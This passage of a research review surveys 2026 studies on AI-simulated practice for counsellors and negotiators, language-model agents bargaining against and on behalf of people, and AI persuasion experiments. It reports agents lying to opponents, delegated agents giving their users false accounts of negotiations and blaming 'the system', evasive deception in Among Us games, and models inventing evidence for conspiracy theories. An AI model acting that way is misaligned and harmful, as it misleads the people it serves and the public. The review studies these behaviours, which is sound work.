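Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested a system called CARE with 94 novice counsellors. Each counsellor chatted with one simulated patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for twenty, and then chatted with a third for ten. Half of them received feedback from a language model during the practice session. It pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their messages, explained them and suggested other wording. Software then measured how often the counsellors' messages in the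 first and last chats showed particular skills:

| Share of messages showing | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Good reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 points | +3.7 points |
| Good questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points | −5.5 points |

The 15-point difference in empathy is the clearest evidence that feedback helped (d = 0.72, p = 0.001). The group with feedback also improved significantly in reflections and questions, but its gains were not significantly larger than the other group's. The comparison between groups matters more than the changes within them, because the first and last chats involved different patients and there was no group without practice. Empathy fell in the group that practiced without feedback, which could partly reflect tiredness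 or a last patient who invited less empathy.

Louie and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation for the uneven results. The simulated patients were sceptical of suggestions, so counsellors in both groups could see that poor advice was not working. But the patients responded similarly to empathic and unempathic remarks, so only the feedback gave counsellors a reason to keep trying to show empathy. If this is right, a simulated counterpart can discourage a good habit by failing to react to it. Counsellors who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, even as their messages showed less empathy.

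Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran a much larger experiment called Lend an Ear. In it, 968 people each had three conversations in which they tried to support a simulated person with a problem such as losing a job or having a relative with cancer. One group received no feedback, another watched two videos lasting 92 seconds in total, a third got personal feedback from an AI coach, and the fourth had both the videos and the coach.

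A language model scored three helpful behaviours, such as encouraging the person to say more, and three unhelpful ones, such as giving unrequested advice. Kumar and colleagues counted an individual as reliably improved only if the change was larger than measurement error could easily explain:

| Between conversations | People who reliably improved | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
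| No feedback | 2.9% | Comparison group |
| Videos | 9.0% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.98 |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% | 1.26 |

Three short conversations without feedback changed very little, perhaps partly because people could not tell how well they were doing. Afterwards, 87 per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but only 9 per cent had done so effectively according to the language model's ratings. The videos also helped, and reduced unrequested advice about as much as the coach did. Some of what people needed was therefore instruction that does not require an AI coach.

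The coach taught the same behaviours that the scoring model measured, so high scores might mean only that people had learned the marking scheme. To check this, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations, and these judges tended to choose the one with the higher score. Kumar and colleagues say that, given the coach's average effect, an observer would prefer the trained conversation about two-thirds of the time. But the statistical model they report gives about 58 per cent for a difference of that size, where chance would be 50 per cent, so the improvement is real but would often be hard to notice.

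A small pilot found no such advantage for feedback. In *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people practised leading a spoken group discussion among simulated participants. Six got AI feedback and six reflected on their own performance. In a new discussion about immigration, the two groups used the techniques about equally well, scoring 0.63 and 0.64 out of 1. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot this small could easily have missed a substantial difference. Nearly everyone said they preferred feedback, including people who had practised without it, so preference is a poor guide to how much feedback improves performance.

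These results seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, whose negotiators improved without a tutor. The difference may be that those negotiators had a score sheet, so they could see what every offer was worth to them and compare the final deal with others they might have made. Counsellors have nothing similar, nor do people in a real dispute over a promotion or a shared flat. Practice alone may therefore be enough to improve at bargaining for points, while less structured negotiations may require someone to point out what went wrong. No trial here has tested this directly by giving feedback to some participants and withholding it from others in the same bargaining task.

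### How far the tests are from a real negotiation

Educational researchers call the use of a skill in a new setting transfer. It is easier to show when the test closely resembles the training and follows it immediately. Most of these studies tested people in that way:

| Training | Final test | When |
|---|---|---|
| BiLAT | Written judgements about similar situations | Same day |
| Bargaining with an agent (Lin and colleagues) | The same task with a different agent | Straight after practice |
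| Rehearsal | A new role-played conflict with a researcher | Straight after practice |
| CARE | A chat with another simulated patient | Same session |
| Lend an Ear | Chats with other simulated people | Same session |

Rehearsal, by Shaikh and colleagues, comes closest to real life because the final opponent was human. Jiang and colleagues write that practice with Rehearsal transfers to "real-world outcomes", but Shaikh and colleagues claim only near transfer, meaning that people could use the skills immediately in a similar setting. The later Delft study followed people for several weeks, but the lasting gains it reports are in knowledge and confidence.

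None of these studies followed trainees into a negotiation where they had a personal stake. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they did not yet know how far BiLAT's lessons would carry over to situations less like the training. The soldiers they hoped to prepare would face people who were frightened or angry and who might not follow the principles in the designers' negotiation textbook.

Researchers could run a stronger test without waiting for a real dispute. They could randomly assign people to practise the job contract with an agent, practise it with a person, or spend the same time reading about negotiation. A month later, everyone would negotiate the tobacco fund with a stranger who did not know how they had trained and would be paid for bargaining hard. If those who had practised got better deals than those who had only read, whether they played Britain or Zimbabwe, familiarity with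 one task or a habit of settling quickly could not easily explain the difference.

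## Language models as negotiators, against people and on their behalf

Language-model agents can bargain in free text, without a menu of offers or a hidden human operator. Zhu and colleagues tested one that ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, against students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. Each side knew only its own values and fallback option and had up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal.

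### Business students against GPT-5

In the first study, the student was selling a property and the agent was buying it. They negotiated only the price, so the problem was purely distributive. Zhu and colleagues measured each side's share of the "pie", meaning the two sides' combined gain over their fallback options.

Some students faced a base agent, GPT-5 with instructions for its role. Others faced a scaffolded agent, which also had the two modules that track what the other side seems to want and plan each round. In the second study, all students faced the scaffolded agent and negotiated a job offer with several issues.

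| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Terms to settle | Price | Salary, bonus, start date, location and others |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Students' average share of the pie | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| Agent's average share of the pie | 60.3% | 46.2% |

In the property sale, GPT-5 took significantly more than half of the pie with or without the added modules. Its share was slightly higher with the modules, but that difference could be due to chance. The students' small lead in the job negotiation could also be due to chance (p = 0.27).

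The property result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because no student played the buyer. When Zhu and colleagues had language models haggle with each other over a contractor's price, they estimated that a model in the better role would win about 62 per cent of the pie against an equally skilled opponent. If the property buyer had a similar advantage, that could account for all of GPT-5's lead.

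The job negotiation avoids this problem because roles were assigned at random. But the students negotiated as a take-home assignment, just after a lesson on trading across issues, so it is unclear whether they did better because of the lesson, the setting or the task.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value the two sides created together, which each side's share does not show. They had two copies of the same model negotiate another job offer, on which pairs of students had averaged 87 per cent of the highest possible joint score. Two GPT-5 agents averaged 96 per cent without the modules and 97 per cent with them. The modules helped weaker negotiators more, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 80 to 90 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75 to 86. With the modules, no model did significantly worse than the students.

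### Fluent talk and poor bargaining

A comparison with students shows who did better, but not how far either was from the best possible play. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a bargaining problem that economists have already solved. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is strong or weak, but the seller doesn't, so a buyer with strong demand has a reason to hide it. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy and each draws sensible conclusions from the other's offers.

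Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If each extra round reduces a deal's value by a tenth, a deal in round three is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in round one. At the rates Liang and Xu used, delay wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain. They treat these rates as a stress test, since two programs can exchange several offers in little time.

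The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. Mid-range models did this in 0.6 per cent and the strongest never did. The instructions gave every agent the formulas for calculating profit, so these losses came from failing to apply them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic, with GPT-4.1 scoring 5.4 per cent for accurate calculation and GPT-5.2 scoring 100. GPT-4.1 still reached deals, so a readable conversation does not show that an agent has correctly calculated the value of its offer.

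Agents do worse when they have to discover what the other side wants. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents product pictures, descriptions and private preferences in tasks such as renting a flat or ordering food. The agents wrote fluently and usually reached a deal, but often missed trades that would have benefited both sides. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100, and average scores fell by 5.7 points in markets with more buyers, sellers or products. The scoring gives extra weight to very good deals and penalises slow ones, so a score is not the percentage of the available value that the agents captured.

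Some programs bargain well without any conversation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers exchange price offers. Each shipper bargains with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then chooses among the agreed deals, so an agent can agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

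One of the two strongest programs, OPT2, fits a straight line to the other side's past offers to predict where they are heading. It then estimates how likely the other side is to accept each possible price, and looks for the one with the highest expected value:

expected value = P(accept) × value of the deal + P(refuse) × value of continuing

Suppose a deal's value runs from 0 for the worst acceptable price to 1 for the target, and continuing to negotiate after a rejection is worth 0.4. A price worth 0.9 with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. A price worth 0.7 with a 70 per cent chance comes to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, so the program makes the more modest demand. The other top program, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers.

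Nine language models competed with OPT2, ML2 and a simple rule-based program called R. Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none, and the other four were inconclusive. Against R, they lost ten and won four, and four were inconclusive. Two of the four wins are misleading because the models beat R largely by failing to get work. A carrier without a job scored zero, while R lost an average of about $61 per negotiation as a carrier.

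The strongest language model, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest average profit of any shipper, though its lead over the other programs was not significant. A DeepSeek model of the same size got a job in only 2.5 per cent of negotiations, mainly because the researchers' computer was too slow to produce its replies within 90 seconds. All nine language models were open and small enough to run on one workstation. The tournament shows that a purpose-built optimiser can beat a small language model at setting prices, but it did not test leading commercial models or bargaining that depends on conversation.

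### Lies, evasion and instructed moods

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge how often the agents lied, and checked its judgements against those of people and other models. Grok 4's lie rate was about 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 40 per cent. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues to 50 per cent in haggling over price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent negotiating only over price relies on stories about costs, urgency or rival quotes, which the other side cannot check.

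Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the value being negotiated. The difference was small, about 1.9 percentage points for a typical gap in lie rates, and this is only a correlation.

Lying took a different form in a game of hidden roles. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with copies of the language model Llama 3.2 playing every part. Most players are crew members doing tasks on a spaceship, and a few are impostors trying to kill them. At meetings, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject.

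Another language model classed 91.2 per cent of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive talk such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." It classed 2.2 per cent as outright falsehoods and 0.7 per cent as concealing a relevant fact, and the rest were unclassifiable or missing. None of these types reliably predicted whether the impostors won.

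Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves vagueness as a low-risk alternative. This is plausible, but a weak model can also be vague because it has lost track of the game. They also conclude that social pressure increases deception, since they found more deception in games with more ejections. But those games also had more meetings, so they would contain more remarks of every kind. The high lie rates in price haggling suggest that a preference for evasion may depend on the model and on how easily others can check a claim.

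Telling an agent to act out an emotion can change whether it makes a deal. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had agents buy and sell 350 consumer products while acting out emotions. They tested every combination of six states for the buyer and the seller, using five models that included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the results by the buyer's emotion. Its last column multiplies the first two to show roughly what a buyer saved per negotiation, counting failed talks as no saving.

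| Buyer's instructed emotion | Talks that ended in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Approximate saving across all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Luca and colleagues emphasise that happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones. But fearful buyers closed so few deals that they saved much less overall. Deal rates were low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was less than the seller had paid for the product, so those negotiations should have ended without a deal.

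Angry buyers made sellers lower their prices fastest, but 87 per cent of these negotiations ended in rejection. Giving the agent only the name of the emotion produced much the same pattern. The models seem to have acted out anger by refusing, but an angry person may still want the product and accept a good price. The results are therefore a poor guide to how anger affects bargaining between people.

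### Agents that bargain for somebody else

A delegated agent negotiates on a person's or company's behalf. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses such agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The surveys described earlier asked which tactics people would authorise, but a person who delegates also needs to know how well the agent negotiates and whether it reports back honestly.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a market the company ran among its employees. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each volunteer then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left an employee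 with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods based on only one of them. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The employees did not know about this difference.

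People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether people could tell the difference, though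 it does show that many were content with the worse agent.

A stronger model does not always take a larger share of the gains when the two sides use different companies' models. Liang and Xu found that when models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers received on average 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when selling to other companies' models. Someone choosing an agent would therefore need to know how it performs in its intended role, as well as how capable it is in general.

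Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Anthropic's market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. In Liang and Xu's experiments, by contrast, the instructions included a number for how costly delay was to each side, which both agents knew. This number influenced how the agents divided the gains more than anything else the researchers varied. A company can bluff, as Ana did about her outside offer, by telling its agent that it is more patient than it really is. A specific number or asking price may give an agent more to act on than "negotiate hard" does.

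In Anthropic's market, people could not intervene once trading began. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens when the user stays involved, with another language model playing the user. They ran 11,200 negotiations in seven bargaining games, using eight models. In negotiations without a user, the agent read the person's preferences in its instructions. When a user was present, the agent had to ask about those preferences in a private chat, could ask for advice at any time, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

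Pan and colleagues also tested a passive user, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and one who took part only at the start:

| User | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
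| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Results improved only when the user contributed to the negotiation. Agents with active users made smaller concessions and held out longer. The gains were largest in games about a single sum of money. Results did not improve significantly in two games where the parties had to divide several kinds of item, perhaps because firmness does not help them find a good trade.

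Much of the misconduct appeared even with a passive user. The most common form was giving the user a false or incomplete account of the talks. In one run, an agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". Agents also exaggerated their users' demands. Although one user described a target as flexible, the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Such behaviour was almost unrelated to payouts, so it looks more like error than strategy.

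Rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6 per cent. Without Haiku, the average would fall from 14.3 per cent to about 9 per cent. A language model made these judgements too, and no real person took part. A real user might ask sharper questions, or might approve a deal without reading the agent's account of it.

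### Models as stand-ins for people

Using one language model to play the user and another to play the opponent makes experiments cheap to run, but the results apply to people only if the models behave like them. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that a model can do in such a study. A solver looks for the best move, while a sampler reproduces the range of things that people might do, including hesitating, conceding late and settling for an imperfect deal. A model that is good at finding the best move does not necessarily reproduce that range well.

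Andric tested models as samplers of negotiating behavior in simulated talks over a regulation, such as limits on banks' trading or electricity cuts in an emergency. Five agents negotiated for up to 15 turns. On each turn, an agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and added a short explanation. If the agents did not agree, an authority decided for them. Andric used fixed rules to classify how each negotiation ended, based mainly on whether at least two parties kept making concessions near the end.

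Agents that kept no organised notes failed to agree in 314 of 315 negotiations. Switching on the models' reasoning mode, in which they think privately before answering, did not help. With it on, GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed far more human in its 15 negotiations in the electricity scenario. Agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of them and no two followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement. A researcher who checked only whether the conversations were varied would have missed this failure.

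Agreement was possible in this task, since simple scripted agents that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 negotiations. Scripted agents that waited for another party to concede first never reached agreement, and the DeepSeek agents' failures looked much the same. Language-model agents that wrote their own notes on concessions and open issues agreed in 141 of 180 negotiations, but giving agents a ready-made summary of the other parties' concessions made no difference.

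For some models, the notes replaced one implausible pattern with another, in which nearly every negotiation ended in compromise. When affected groups negotiate a regulation in the United States, they reach full consensus about a third of the time. Andric did not have people play the same scenarios, so the correct rate for this task is unknown, but rates near 0 or 100 per cent would be surprising.

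The outcome also depended heavily on the setup in the other simulations. Liang and Xu's agents agreed almost every time, while Luca and colleagues' angry buyers almost never did. These results are direct evidence of how such agents deal with each other, as they did in Anthropic's market, but weaker evidence of how a negotiation with a person would go, since a person may take offence, get bored or insist on an equal split.

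Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison here between how models do against other models and how they do against people. Among the base agents, GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a price with other models, and it also beat the students at this. In negotiations over several issues, it was one of several strong models with similar scores, and it did not beat the students. The two sets of results agree, but GPT-5 was the only model that bargained with people, so it remains untested whether a model that ranks higher against other models would also get more from people.

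## Controlled experiments in which the agent persuades the person

Only experiments with real people can show how far an agent changes human opinions. Most follow the pattern described earlier, with ratings before and after a conversation and a control group. The researchers assign partners at random, so the groups are alike on average beforehand.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals. Software connected each participant with either a language model or a human persuader who was online at the time, without telling them which. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

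### Language models against champion debaters

The experiments used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the policy conversations, all of them had instructions to persuade by providing information. They competed with four groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
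| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The shifts are measured on a 100-point scale relative to the control group. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in the job. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

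The models also persuaded more of the people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking to a model, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. The best, a debater, was estimated to be 4 points below the AI average. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could mask a real outlier. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

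To help the debaters catch up, the team brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The models still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. Each figure compares the debaters only with the models in the same experiment.

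In the fourth experiment, which measured donations from a £1 bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the model, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

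The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the headline ratio of more than three to one, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model also had instructions, based on earlier research into what moves people to act, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The canvassers relied on their professional experience and had to type.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a new donation offer about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

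These results all come from written conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers as participants. The team disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders could not use prepared text, and also stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers might do much better face to face, and so might a friend or family doctor the other person already trusts.

### Speed, length and facts

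The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test whether this explained the models' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to roughly the debaters' pace and length. The limited models did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and did 4.2 points worse than models without limits.

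This is strong evidence, because the team assigned the limits at random. But speed and length changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Long replies might persuade people by giving more reasons, or fast replies by leaving them less time to think of objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. Models without limits made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for limited ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness. This correlation is between group averages, so it does not mean that the number of claims would predict how one person responds.

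The debaters fit this account less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, so the average must have risen from about three claims to between four and five. The limited models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or had some other strength that the number of claims doesn't measure.

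Other comparisons also found that the machine writes more. In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and made more arguments. It also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, and agreed with people more often. The human persuaders were better at asking questions. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered, because they all occurred together.

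*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggests a different cause. In its first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards particular answers in a quiz. An analysis of the wording suggested that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models in their own conversations used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for such wording did not reduce the models' lead.

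*Just the Facts* (2026) tested elements of the AI's persuasion one at a time, in conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. When told to be as brief as possible, the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but its effect was not detectably weaker. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced the effect by about 7 points.

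The brief version's success doesn't rule out the idea that volume matters. The brief version still made almost 18 claims per conversation, far more than any debater, and could still reply instantly. If each extra claim adds less than the one before, cutting a large number of claims by a third may reduce persuasion only a little, while falling from 37 to 12 reduces it a lot. The results also suggest that length matters mainly because it makes room for facts and reasons.

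### Why earlier comparisons found little difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, language models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09).

The studies behind the average differ greatly. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations older than the models that beat the debaters. A model that writes one short text has little chance to use its speed or answer objections. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the type of model, the topic and the format together, the AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 results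 are too few to support such an analysis.

Age and format may not be the whole explanation, because the same analysis implies almost no difference between AI and people in political conversations that used Claude models. Instructions probably matter too. Telling models to rely on facts made them more persuasive in the 2025 experiments described earlier, which involved almost 77,000 people and 19 models according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models that strategy from the start. The human persuaders' motivation is unlikely to explain why the models did so well in 2026, since those persuaders were unusually well paid and prepared.

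An experiment in Hebrew shows that a study's design can remove a model's advantage over human persuaders. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 people discuss five policy questions on the messaging service Telegram or read short texts about them. Participants knew whether their partner was human. Those who chatted with a GPT-4 agent changed 19.2 per cent of their answers, and those who chatted with a person changed 23.6 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

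The agent in that experiment had to be concise. A second model summarised each message and rewrote it in the participant's own style before sending it. The agent also held randomly chosen opinions, so it sometimes already agreed with the participant. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the explanation based on volume would predict parity for such an agent.

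*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* also found no significant difference in persuasiveness among a chatbot, human persuaders and a fixed text. Each moved people about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions on immigration, although people enjoyed the chatbot more.

The US election experiment that Vargiu and Nai summarise found much smaller effects, of around 2 to 3 points. It is part of a 2025 *Nature* study that did not compare AI with human persuaders, so it does not conflict with AI being as persuasive as humans or more so. The effects were probably smaller because most Americans had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, whereas fewer people have thought hard about a particular British policy. Arguments about the candidates' policies worked better than arguments about their personalities.

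The same study found larger effects in Canada and Poland. According to The Spokesman-Review, about one in ten voters there said they had moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States. These counts depend on how many people were close to changing sides, so they cannot be compared directly with average shifts on a scale.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

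If people respond to the number of claims, false claims may work as well as true ones. In the debaters' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The team's fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

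One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent.

The average results for six versions of the experiment were:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
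|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither arguing for a conspiracy theory nor arguing against one was consistently more effective. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions unless it had to be accurate, while Claude was more effective when promoting a theory and Gemini when arguing against one. Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. Yet people in that experiment rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and felt that it gave them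 more new information.

The instruction to be accurate reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly affected the case against them. Part of the reduction occurred because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it still raised belief, with 64 per cent of the standard model's effect.

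A persuader who makes only true statements can still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. The disguised queen in *A Tough Sell* does this when she truthfully warns Snow White about her stepmother. A rule against false statements therefore removes only some of the danger.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed instructions to promote the theory, but GPT-5.2 followed them in only 21 per cent of conversations. It mostly argued against the theory, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points as a result.

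Corrections worked well. After the conversations with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, participants learned that the model had misled them, and another copy of it rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The test was unusually favourable, however, because the correction came immediately, addressed each false claim and came with an admission of deceit. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one only after repeating the false claims for months.

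In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against a theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful with a claim when their reputation depends on it. However, they knew that nothing would be published, so the result only shows what they said they would do.

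Quizzes allow a cleaner test, because each question has a right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in people's first trials 82 per cent of the time with true answers and 60 per cent with false ones. In the final trials, the rates were 81 and 78 per cent.

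People were much less sure of their own answers in the final trials, with an average confidence of 47 against 90 in the first ones, so the results don't necessarily show that people become less wary with experience. Someone who doubts their own answer has less reason to resist a wrong one, so the truth may help mainly when people already have some grounds for their opinion.

### Arguing back

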